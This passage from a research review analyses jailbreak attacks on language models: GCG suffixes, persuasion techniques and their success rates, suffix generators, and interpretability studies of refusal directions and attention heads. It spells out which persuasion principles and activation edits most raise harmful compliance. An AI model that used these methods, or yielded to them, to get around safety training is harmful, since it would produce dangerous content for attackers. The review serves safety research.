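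However, the suffix mattered even with the same translator and target. Against GPT-4o mini, translations of five suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded between 28.0% and 36.5% of the time, and translations of five from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 42.5% and 65.5%. If the translator had supplied everything, the source of the suffix should not have mattered this much. The suffixes might still have been only starting points, with some fragments happening to prompt the translator to write better jailbreaks.

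In all these comparisons, the translator had a real suffix to work from. None tested the same translator, with the same instructions, on a random string or a suffix that had failed. The closest comparison is with other rewriting attacks that used the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write prompts. PAIR succeeded 30.0% of the time, persuasive paraphrases 30.3%, and TAP, a branching version of PAIR, 46.5%. All three did worse than the basic translation method, but they also gave the model different instructions.

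Li and colleagues did test some of the translated content separately, by adding rules about tone and style from one translation to an existing jailbreak template written by other researchers. The template's success rate rose from 60.5% to 73.5% on GPT-4 Turbo and from 92.5% to 96.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rules therefore help jailbreak a model when written in plain English, but this does not show that the original suffix worked by conveying them.

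### Persuasion as people practise it

Research on persuasion starts with prompts whose meaning is plain. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) adopts a common definition of persuasion as intentional human communication that aims to influence others by altering their beliefs, values or attitudes. An optimised suffix meets only part of this definition, because the attacker intends a result but nobody wrote the suffix as a message. The search would accept any string that produced the right opening in the model's response.

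Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, ran the first large test of human persuasion techniques on chat models. They took forty techniques from social science, grouped them into fifteen strategies, and trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite a harmful request using any of the techniques. In a first study, they generated 33,600 prompts from 42 requests and sent them to GPT-3.5, which had refused all the requests when asked plainly. Logical appeals and authority endorsements worked best, succeeding more than 60% of the time on some kinds of request, while threats did poorly. The best technique varied with the subject. For example, logical appeals worked well for requests for unlicensed legal advice but less well for political campaigning.

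A second study used 50 requests and tried the techniques one after another until one worked. With up to ten passes through all forty techniques, the attack succeeded on 92% of requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 94% for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4. That allowed up to 400 attempts per request, which makes the rates less impressive. With three passes, the rates were 68%, 86% and 88%, and the attack failed on every request for two Claude models. All these models are now old, and the results are mainly useful as history.

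Zeng and colleagues compared persuasive prompts with plain requests, which makes it hard to tell how much of the effect came from persuasion. A persuasive rewrite is longer than the original, sounds more natural and often changes what the user is asking for. In one of their examples, the user claims a professional role, says the purpose is protective and asks for a paraphrased example of the harmful material. A neutral rewrite of the same length might also have succeeded some of the time.

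They also reported that defences designed for persuasive prompts worked against other kinds of jailbreak, and took this as a hint that persuasion and other jailbreaks are connected. But two of the defences, safety instructions in the system prompt and summarising the user's message before the model answers it, could work against attacks that have nothing in common. Safety instructions can make a model more cautious about everything, and a summary can remove a string of gibberish as easily as an emotional story.

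Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, dealt with the comparison problem by giving every persuasive prompt a matched control. The persuasive prompts used seven principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. For authority, the persuasive prompt mentioned an endorsement by a famous AI developer, and the control mentioned one by a person who knew nothing about AI. The prompts asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. Across 28,000 conversations, it complied with 33.3% of the controls and 72.0% of the persuasive prompts.

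*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same team, tested three commercial models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. It used requests about six regulated substances in 126,000 conversations. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The table gives the share of conversations in which the models complied. The 2025 figures are for the request to insult the user.

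| Principle | What the persuasive prompt adds | 2025, control | 2025, persuasive | 2026, control | 2026, persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A respected figure | 32% | 72% | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | A smaller request first | 19% | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise | 28% | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour to the model | 12% | 23% | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time pressure | 13% | 85% | 54% | 63% |
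| Social proof | Others doing the same | 90% | 96% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A shared identity | 2% | 47% | 23% | 45% |

Small changes in wording could have large effects. *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, an article in Knowledge at Wharton, which is published by the business school where several of the researchers work, describes a prompt to Claude Haiku 4.5 in which either a stranger or the listener's sister asked for the synthesis of a steroid. The model complied 6% of the time for the stranger and 66% for the sister. Because the request itself did not change, milder wording cannot explain the difference.

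Commitment had one of the largest effects in both studies, but it is the hardest to interpret as persuasion. In the persuasive version, the model had already answered a related, easier request in the same conversation, while the control went straight to the harder one. The model could continue from this example of its own compliance, which might have raised compliance without any sense of obligation. Excluding commitment, the average increase in the 2026 study falls from 16 points to about 12.

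The 2026 study also selected substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This made differences easier to detect, but it means the results are about borderline requests, and a model that firmly refuses may be much harder to persuade. The smaller increase in 2026 does not by itself show that newer models resist persuasion better, because the earlier study used a smaller, non-reasoning model and an easier request. The newer models did sometimes identify the tactics in their reasoning, writing that the user was trying to flatter them.

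Meincke and colleagues' best guess is that the principles work because models learn from human text that people tend to defer to experts, return favours and help members of their own group, and because human feedback then rewards cooperative answers. On this account, a social cue induces compliance because compliance usually follows it in human writing. The cue could work without changing whether the model judges the request harmful.

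The tactics on these lists barely overlap with those found in suffixes. The published examples of readable and translated suffixes mostly specify how the model should answer, and the ones that set a fictional scene are closest to what people do when they rewrite a request. Praise, favours, shared identity and social proof are largely absent. This may be because the search only rewards an affirmative opening, and instructions about the answer are a more direct way to get one.

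### Whether a suffix depends on its request

A good argument for granting a request usually depends on the request. Someone who wants help with a dangerous chemical might claim to be a safety inspector, but that claim would make little sense in a request for a defamatory article. If a suffix works with almost any request, its effect cannot depend on an argument specific to one of them.

*SALSA* (Rajput and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found for three open models. The network learned to produce new suffixes of up to 20 tokens without being given any requests. For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers generated 100 suffixes and counted the request as a success if any of them worked. The attack succeeded on 96% of requests for Llama-2-13B-Chat and 100% for Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, none of which had contributed to the training data.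 Among commercial models, it succeeded on 99% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% for GPT-4o, both of which are now old.

Rajput and colleagues conclude that suffixes reflect a shared adversarial structure and are not purely specific to individual requests. However, a single suffix worked for only 5% of requests on Llama-2-13B-Chat. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, the share of requests that succeeded within $N$ attempts would be $1 - 0.95^N$, which is close to what they found.

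| Suffixes tried per request | Measured success | Expected from independent 5% chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The high success rates therefore come mostly from repeated attempts with weak suffixes. The shortfall at 50 and 100 attempts suggests that a few requests are harder than the rest, though the 5% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 100 requests. Suffixes written without any knowledge of the request still sometimes worked, so success does not require a reason tailored to the request.

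Some tactics may still be general. A fictional setting, a claim of authority or an instruction about how to begin can be added to almost any request, and Zhu and colleagues' readable suffixes also worked on requests they had not been optimised for. But Ben-Tov and colleagues found that only some GCG suffixes work on many unseen requests, so a collection may contain a few general ones and many that are specific to the request they were made for.

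The network's simplicity is a further reason to doubt that its suffixes work by persuasion. It had two small layers and learned only from other suffixes, so it could recombine fragments but lacked the general knowledge of language needed to compose an argument. The fragments could still carry instructions. GCG had optimised every training suffix to make a model begin its reply affirmatively, and about three quarters of the suffixes came from a single model. Some of the structure that the network learned may therefore reflect that objective. Training it on suffixes found with a different objective would show how much of the structure remains.

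## The refusal direction as a common target

Jailbreak prompts that share no words can still have the same effect on a model's activations. The best-supported candidate for this shared effect is a weaker signal along the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues computed from the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Optimised suffixes weaken that signal, and so do many handwritten jailbreaks. Whether jailbreaks have one common target depends on whether refusal follows a single direction and on which attacks researchers have compared.

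### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models from five families. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far less often, and a separate classifier rated many of their answers unsafe. Adding it made Gemma 7B decline to list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

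The researchers chose each direction for its effect on refusal, so the result shows that every model they tried has at least one such direction, but not that it has only one.

They also edited the models' weights so that no layer could write along the direction, which is equivalent to removing the direction while the model runs. The table compares this edit with other attacks on 159 harmful requests. All figures except those in the fourth column are for models given their default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation).

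| Model | Plain request | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt | GCG, tuned to each request | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% | 51.5% |

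On the Qwen models, removing the direction worked about as well as a suffix tuned to each request, as one would expect if suffixes work by suppressing it. The Llama 2 results fit this explanation less well. If GCG's suffixes only suppressed the direction, removing it completely should have been at least as effective, but on the 70-billion-parameter model GCG succeeded about eight times as often. The suffixes may also make an affirmative opening more likely in some other way. Removing the direction worked far better without the system prompt, so the prompt seems to support refusal in a way that doesn't depend on the direction. Arditi and colleagues found that the prompt's wording did not fully explain the difference.

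In an analysis they call preliminary, Arditi and colleagues also found that suffixes interfered with the spread of the refusal direction between token positions. A signal that arises while the model reads the request must reach the template tokens before it can affect the answer. This fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' result that GCG jailbreaks fail when the template tokens cannot attend to the suffix. Arditi and colleagues did not do the same analysis for PAIR, and the table gives only its success rates.

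### Vectors from one jailbreak that stop another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery compared many kinds of jailbreak inside the same models. They started from 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak, most of them taken from Wei and colleagues. For each type $j$, they took a request $x$ and its jailbroken version $x_j$, recorded the activation at the last token of the instruction in a middle layer, and averaged the difference over a set $D$ of 282 requests:

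$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left[h(x_j) - h(x)\right].$$

An early version of the study had no vector for an optimised suffix because the researchers had reused a ready-made one, which succeeded on only about 3% of requests to Vicuna 13B, too few to build a meaningful vector. They then ran GCG separately for each request, which raised the rate to 85.5%. The version published in 2026 includes vectors from these suffixes and adds three Llama models.

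Each type of jailbreak changes a model's activations in its own way. When Ball and colleagues plotted these changes, prompts of the same type formed clusters. This was true even of GCG's prompts, although each request had a different string of gibberish attached. On the Vicuna models, jailbreaks that restrict the style of the answer also fell close together, as did those that use fiction.

The vectors are nevertheless fairly similar, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 in each model, according to the 2026 version. Some similarity is expected because a language model's activations tend to cluster in one part of the space whatever the text. To check for this, Ball and colleagues built two control vectors, one from requests translated into Italian and one from happy and sad statements. Both were less similar to the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors were to each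 other, though the gap was smaller on MPT 7B. The Italian prompts rarely worked as jailbreaks, so the real jailbreaks may still resemble each other only because they succeed, the confound described earlier.

Steering provides stronger evidence. For each type, the researchers took 20 successful jailbreaks that they had not used to build the vectors, and subtracted a vector at every token while the model answered. They scaled all the vectors to the same length and used a random vector of that length as the control. The table shows the results for the GCG jailbreaks.

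| Model | GCG jailbreaks still working after subtracting vectors from hand-written types | After subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | None for ten of twelve vectors, at most 10% for the others | 65% |
| Vicuna 7B | None for ten of twelve vectors, at most 15% for the others | 60% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | None for ten of eleven vectors, 5% for the other | 70% |

Each test used 20 prompts, so 5% is a single prompt. In the other direction, subtracting the GCG vector stopped every hand-written jailbreak in the test, 240 on each Vicuna model and 220 on Qwen. Adding the GCG vector to plain harmful requests made these three models comply 79% to 93% of the time, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

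Ball and colleagues tested the Llama models with an attack that combines a hypothetical scenario, rules against refusing and a suffix found by random search. They did not use GCG, for which other researchers had reported very low success rates on these models. Subtracting jailbreak vectors blocked nearly all successful jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B and most of them on Llama 3.2 3B, but the tests had only 37 to 50 prompts per model. Because the attack combines written instructions with a suffix, the results cannot show whether the two work alike.

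### How much of the transfer comes from refusal

The vectors may block each other's jailbreaks because every jailbreak lowers the refusal signal. Each jailbreak vector would then contain some "less refusal", and subtracting it would add refusal back. Ball and colleagues could test this because they had also computed what they call a harmfulness vector, by subtracting activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. Despite its name, they built it much as Arditi and colleagues built the refusal direction, and adding it made models refuse harmless questions. In every model except MPT 7B, the jailbreak vectors pointed moderately strongly away from the harmfulness vector.

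They removed this component from each jailbreak vector and repeated the steering test with what was left. The figures are the average shares of jailbreaks that still worked.

| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Refusal-related component taken out | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
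| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

The reduced vectors kept only about 30% of the full vectors' advantage over a random vector on the Vicuna models and Llama 2, about half on Qwen, and nearly all on MPT. The refusal-related component therefore explains most of the transfer in the Vicuna models and Llama 2 but almost none in MPT.

Taking the component out made the vectors only slightly less similar to one another, so they must share something else. Suppose two jailbreak vectors each have a cosine of $c$ with the refusal direction, and their remaining parts have a cosine of $\rho$ with each other. The cosine between the full vectors is

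$$c^2 + (1 - c^2)\,\rho.$$

If $c$ is −0.5 and the full vectors have a cosine of 0.55, then $\rho$ is 0.4. The shared refusal component contributes 0.25 of the 0.55, a little under half. The rest could reflect a second mechanism that jailbreaks share, or something less interesting, such as the extra text around the request. A vector built from harmless text of similar length would help to separate these. Ball and colleagues also point out that a single direction may not capture everything the model represents about harm, in which case some of that information would remain in the vectors after the refusal component is removed.

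Steering at this strength also has side effects. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, subtracting jailbreak vectors lowered accuracy by up to 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 in the Llama models and 16 in Qwen. Qwen had the cleanest transfer results but was also damaged most, so part of its apparent return to safe behaviour may come from pushing the activations far from where they normally lie.

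### What predicts whether a suffix works

Steering forces a model's activations back towards refusal. A separate question is whether, without steering, the suffixes that most reduce the signal along the refusal direction are the ones that work. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four models, and then tried every suffix on the requests it had not been optimised for.

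They measured three things for each pair of request and suffix. Refusal connectivity is how strongly the plain request already activates the refusal direction. Suffix push is how far the suffix lowers that activation. Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the refusal direction, in other words how much it changes everything else. If $h$ is the activation for the plain request, $h'$ the activation with the suffix and $\hat r$ the refusal direction, then, up to a constant scale,

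$$\text{push} = \hat r \cdot h - \hat r \cdot h', \qquad \text{orthogonal shift} = \left\lVert (h' - h) - \left[\hat r \cdot (h' - h)\right]\hat r \right\rVert.$$

In the two-number example from the first section, where $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8), a suffix that moves a harmful request from (4, 7) to (6, 3) has a push of 2 and an orthogonal shift of 4, so most of the movement is unrelated to refusal.

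The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicts success from all three measures. The table converts their results into odds ratios. A value of 21 means that raising the measure by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by 21 when the other measures are at their averages, and a value below 1 means raising the measure makes success less likely.

| Measure | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
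|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | 0.28 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.84 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 21 | 31 | 37 | 2.9 |
| Orthogonal shift | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.7 |

Suffix push has the largest effect in three of the models. In Vicuna the request matters more, probably because requests vary so much in how strongly they activate that model's refusal direction. Orthogonal shift matters less, and its effect changes sign from one model to another. It predicted success in all four models on its own, but little of this effect remains once suffix push is included, since suffixes that change activations a lot tend to do so in every direction. The similarity between the request a suffix was optimised for and the one it was tried on explained less than 5% of the variation in every model.

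Ball, Hasrati and colleagues also extended Arditi and colleagues' analysis of suffixes. In all four models, plain harmful requests aligned most closely with the refusal direction. The three least successful suffixes reduced this alignment slightly, and the three most successful reduced it a great deal. This is better evidence than a comparison of successful jailbreaks alone, because the failed suffixes are also gibberish from the same search. The outcome confound remains, though, because the measurements come from the end of the instruction.

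An experiment on Llama 3.2 1B helps separate cause from consequence. When the researchers added a reward for suffix push to GCG's objective, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, and stronger rewards made it worse. A reward for orthogonal shift raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7%, but in a much smaller test (29 successes before, 53 after). So shifts unrelated to refusal, which looked secondary in the statistics, had at least as large an effect here. Llama 3.2 is also the model that the three measures explain least well.

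Gradient-based attacks on different requests also tend to move activations the same way. LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, followed GCG's search step by step on Llama 2 7B. They found that the average change in activations was highly similar across stages and requests, and pointed further from refusal as the search went on. They conclude that such an attack gradually moves prompts along a single compliance direction.

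LeVi and colleagues define a separate compliance direction for each attack and collection of requests. They found that GCG on one request resembles GCG on another, which does not show that GCG shares a direction with any other method. They read earlier research as showing one refusal direction with several compliance directions opposed to it. Two attacks could therefore both move a model's activations away from refusal while otherwise changing them in quite different ways. LeVi and colleagues also warn that attacks which all follow one compliance direction may be of little use for making models robust to other jailbreaks.

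### Templates are not rewrites

None of these studies examined the activations that PAIR or a similar rewriting attack produces. The table lists the jailbreaks each study examined.

| Study | Jailbreaks examined inside the model | Compares gradient-based attacks with rewriting? |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Optimised suffixes | No, PAIR appears only as a success rate |
| Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery | GCG suffixes and hand-written jailbreaks | Only in part, as the hand-written jailbreaks are mostly fixed templates |
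| Ball, Hasrati and colleagues | GCG suffixes | No |
| LeVi and colleagues | GCG suffixes | No |

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery compare gibberish with readable text, since hand-written templates are fluent. But most of their templates put fixed instructions around a request without changing its wording. PAIR rewrites the request itself, so the refusal signal could also fall because the new wording is milder. This can't explain a drop when the template keeps the original words.

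Ball, Hasrati and colleagues had Vicuna rephrase each request ten times. Versions that activated the refusal direction less tended to be easier to jailbreak with a suffix, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2). The rephrasings were not jailbreaks in their own right, since Vicuna was not instructed to keep trying until the target complied.

### Refusal in more than one direction

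The idea of a common target is simplest if refusal has only one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises later work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) that disputes the single direction. They used gradients to search for directions that control refusal and found cones of them. Any mixture, with positive weights, of two directions on the edges of such a cone also controls refusal. According to this summary, telling separate mechanisms apart also requires accounting for nonlinear effects. Two perpendicular directions can still interact, because changing one may alter the other in later layers.

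When a cone of directions controls refusal, two different attacks can look alike. Suppose that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both control refusal, and a researcher measures along their mixture (0.6, 0.8). A suffix changes the activation by (−5, 0) and a rewritten request changes it by (0, −5). Along the measured direction the changes are −3 and −4, so both attacks seem to suppress the same refusal direction. But the cosine between the two changes is 0, because each attack lowers a component that the other leaves unchanged.

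In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built 11 refusal directions from sets of prompts that a model should not simply answer, including requests for hate speech or help with crime, questions too vague to answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat it as a person. On Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for unsafe requests were more similar to each other than to those for vague or impossible ones.

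Joad and colleagues take cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as evidence that the directions are distinct, while Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery take cosines in the same range as evidence that different jailbreaks share a mechanism. Both readings are defensible, because two vectors with a cosine of 0.5 have a substantial common part and a larger part that differs. We therefore cannot tell from the cosine alone whether two jailbreaks work the same way.

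The steering results of Joad and colleagues bear more directly on the transfer test. Although the 11 directions differed, adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. As the steering strength increased, the model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information. Vectors with different origins and geometry can therefore have nearly the same effect on refusal. A vector from a role-play jailbreak could block a GCG jailbreak for the same reason, because it and the GCG vector both push the model towards refusal in general.

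Removing directions showed the differences more clearly. With the direction for unsafe requests removed, the models almost stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the vague, impossible or humanising requests. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusal broadly. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, while a long tail of others was specific to particular styles or subjects.

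Jailbreaks might still have a common target in a weaker sense, if they all act on the shared core of refusal features but differ in their effect on the rest. Most of the directions that remain after removing the safety direction concern requests that are not harmful, so they may matter little for jailbreaks. But Joad and colleagues deliberately excluded jailbroken prompts when selecting their refusal features, so their results do not show which features an attack suppresses. Their method could test this by measuring how far a GCG suffix and a PAIR prompt lower each feature for the same request. If both mainly lowered the shared core, they would have a common target even though refusal has many parts. If the suffix lowered the core and the rewritten request lowered features tied to its subject, activation along the single averaged direction would fall equally for both and hide the difference.

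## A suffix and a rewritten prompt compared inside the model

A drop along the refusal direction can come from two different changes, because the direction combines a stronger tendency to refuse with a weaker tendency to agree. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the strength of agreement and the strength of refusal. A harmless request gives (1, 0) and a harmful one gives (0, 1), so the refusal direction is their difference, (−1, 1). An attack that raises agreement and leaves refusal unchanged gives (1, 1). An attack that removes refusal without raising agreement gives (0, 0). Both have a dot product of 0 with the refusal direction, halfway between the harmful request (1) and the harmless one (−1).

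Telling these attacks apart requires measuring the two signals separately. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven attacks on five open models. The seven include both GCG and PAIR, so the study directly compares a gradient-based attack with a rewriting attack, a comparison that research on the refusal direction lacks.

### Finding a head for refusal and a head for agreement

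Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own vector to the current token's activation. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, and He and colleagues looked for those that push the first word of the answer towards refusal or agreement.

They began by training probes to separate 200 harmful requests from harmless versions written by GPT-4, in which, for example, a request about stealing personal information became one about protecting it. From about the tenth layer of Llama-2-7B, the probes came close to 99% accuracy. Each probe supplies a direction, and they found the words that direction favours most by using the matrix that turns the model's last activation into a score for every word. The words at the two ends of the direction were "Sure" and "Sorry" in Llama-2-7B, and "Title" and "Unfortunately" in Vicuna-7B.

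They then scored each head by how much it favours the refusing word over the agreeing one. If $F(x)$ is the head's output for prompt $x$, and $u_{-}$ and $u_{+}$ are the vectors for the refusing and agreeing words, the refusal score is

$$rs(x) = F(x)\cdot u_{-} - F(x)\cdot u_{+}.$$

A head that adds 2 to the score of "Sorry" and subtracts 0.5 from the score of "Sure" has a refusal score of 2.5. Alone, this head multiplies the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12. He and colleagues averaged the scores over harmful requests to find refusal heads and over harmless requests to find agreement heads, then ranked the heads and cut each ranking at its largest gap. In Llama-2-7B, one head of each kind stood out: head 14 of layer 21 for refusal and head 4 of layer 26 for agreement.

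Vicuna-7B has the same two heads. It shares a base model with the chat version of Llama 2 but was trained differently afterwards, so the heads may predate Meta's safety training. On harmless requests, the refusal head favours greetings such as "Hello" and "welcome", which suggests that it deals with polite openings in general. He and colleagues identified the heads only by their contribution to the output and did not switch them off to see whether refusals changed. The scores therefore measure how strongly a model favours certain opening words, not whether it will comply.

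### GCG and PAIR on five models

He and colleagues scaled each head's scores separately, so that 1 is the agreement head's average on harmless requests or the refusal head's average on harmful ones. On a plain harmful request, the agreement head scores between −0.34 and 0.16, depending on the model.

| Model | Agreement, GCG | Agreement, PAIR | Refusal, GCG | Refusal, PAIR | Refusal, harmless request |
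|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

GCG and PAIR have nearly the same effect in Llama-2-7B. Under both attacks, the agreement head is almost as active as on a harmless request, while the refusal head is as active as on a harmful one (0.9997 in each case). The attacks also have similar effects in Llama-3-8B, but their effects differ in the other three models. In Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-13B, GCG raises the agreement head's activity to its level on harmless requests and weakens the refusal head somewhat, whereas PAIR raises the agreement head's activity much less and barely affects the refusal head. In Vicuna-7B, PAIR weakens the refusal head by 31%, while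 GCG does not weaken it.

Both attacks always raise agreement, but their other effects vary between models. The same attack can weaken refusal in one model and not in another, even when the models are as closely related as Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B.

He and colleagues conclude that all seven attacks suppress the refusal signal and strengthen the agreement signal, to different degrees. Their results support the claim about agreement, although some of the increases are tiny. The claim about refusal is poorly supported. In 8 of the 35 combinations of attack and model, the refusal head kept at least 98% of its strength, and 5 of those 8 involve GCG or PAIR. He and colleagues themselves note that GCG caused no decrease in Llama-2-7B.

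The close match in Llama-2-7B also needs some caution, because averages over unrelated prompts rarely agree to four decimal places. The figure 0.9997 appears again in the paper's text as the refusal score of an attack called DeepInception, but the table gives 0.0997. The text uses this score as an example of complete suppression, so 0.9997 must be a misprint there, and the figures for GCG and PAIR may be worth rechecking too.

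GCG's agreement scores are high partly because it optimises for an affirmative opening, and in Llama-2-7B the agreement score measures the push towards the word "Sure". PAIR does not specify an opening, and its prompts often ask for a scene or a character's speech, so the answer may begin with neither "Sure" nor "Sorry". A low agreement score for PAIR could therefore mean that the model agreed but used different words.

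Vicuna-13B is the hardest case to explain. Under PAIR, its refusal head is at 0.99 and its agreement head at only 0.34, close to the values for a plain harmful request, yet PAIR succeeded on 52% of requests. He and colleagues do not say whether they averaged over successful prompts only. If they included failures, the model refused about half of the prompts behind these two numbers.

### Two routes to the same balance

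The other attacks show how differently jailbreaks can work. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B. He and colleagues summarise how far an attack shifts the two heads with the balance, which is the agreement score minus the refusal score.

| Prompt | General idea | Agreement | Refusal | Balance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.08 | |
| Plain harmful request | | −0.02 | 1.00 | −1.02 | 0% |
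| DeepInception | Stories within stories | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 36% |
| ReNeLLM | Request placed inside another task | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 41% |
| CodeChameleon | Encrypted request | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 37% |
| GCG | Optimised suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 24% |
| PAIR | Rewritten request | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 30% |
| GPTFuzz | Automatically varied templates | 0.07 | 0.28 | −0.21 | 26% |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | Templates refined by a genetic algorithm | 0.02 | 0.76 | −0.74 | 23% |

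GCG and GPTFuzz have similar success rates and a similar balance of agreement and refusal, but they change different signals. GCG raised agreement to nearly its full strength and left refusal unchanged, while GPTFuzz removed about 70% of the refusal signal and added almost no agreement. On this model, PAIR's fluent prompts act much more like GCG's gibberish than like the other readable attacks.

The three attacks with a positive balance were also the three most successful, and AutoDAN had both the lowest balance and the lowest success rate. This pattern is consistent with compliance depending on the balance between the two signals, but it would also be expected if the averages include failed prompts, because an attack that fails more often would look more like a refusal on average. The pattern does not hold in Vicuna-7B. CodeChameleon and GCG succeeded most often there (68% and 66%), with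 balances of −0.50 and −0.39, while DeepInception had the only positive balance and succeeded on 49% of requests.

He and colleagues also looked at which words each layer of Llama-2-7B favours as the answer begins. For one GCG prompt, agreeing and refusing words both appear among the five most likely, and the agreeing words rank higher in the last few layers. For one PAIR prompt, no agreeing words appear, and refusing words stay likely from the middle layers to the last, just as for a plain harmful request. This is hard to reconcile with the agreement score of 0.98 for PAIR in the same model. A single head can push towards agreement while the rest of the model outweighs it, and one example may not be typical.

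He and colleagues found that some jailbroken answers open with an apology and a refusal, then give the harmful content anyway, which may also explain some of the PAIR results. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strongly active for the first few words, then became less active as the model began to help. A measurement taken just before the answer would record such a prompt as a refusal, even though the attack succeeded.

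### Changing the heads directly

Interventions give better evidence that the two signals are separate. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) measures how individual attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat affect a jailbreak that exploits the model's tendency to continue a text. Switching off some heads, which the paper calls safety heads, raised the attack success rate on all three datasets, and switching off others, which it calls continuation heads, lowered it. An attack could therefore succeed by weakening the safety heads or by activating the continuation heads more strongly, which matches the distinction between less refusal and more agreement. The paper's example heads are not the two that He and colleagues found, so neither study has located the only place that determines whether a model refuses or complies.

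Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, searched for attention heads that jailbreaks disable. They gathered about 10,000 attack prompts from methods including GCG, PAIR and Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN, and kept only those where the model refused the original request and answered the attacked version. That left 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B. They then measured how much each head contributes to the refusal direction on harmless, harmful and attacked requests.

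In each model, about 20 heads contributed strongly on plain harmful requests but much less under attack, and most were in the first four layers. A similar number, mainly in the middle layers, contributed more under attack than before. To test the heads that attacks suppress, Yin and colleagues weakened them while the model read plain harmful requests. Weakening eight of them raised the success rate from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama-3-8B and 81.6% in Llama-2-7B. Weakening about 20 random heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%.

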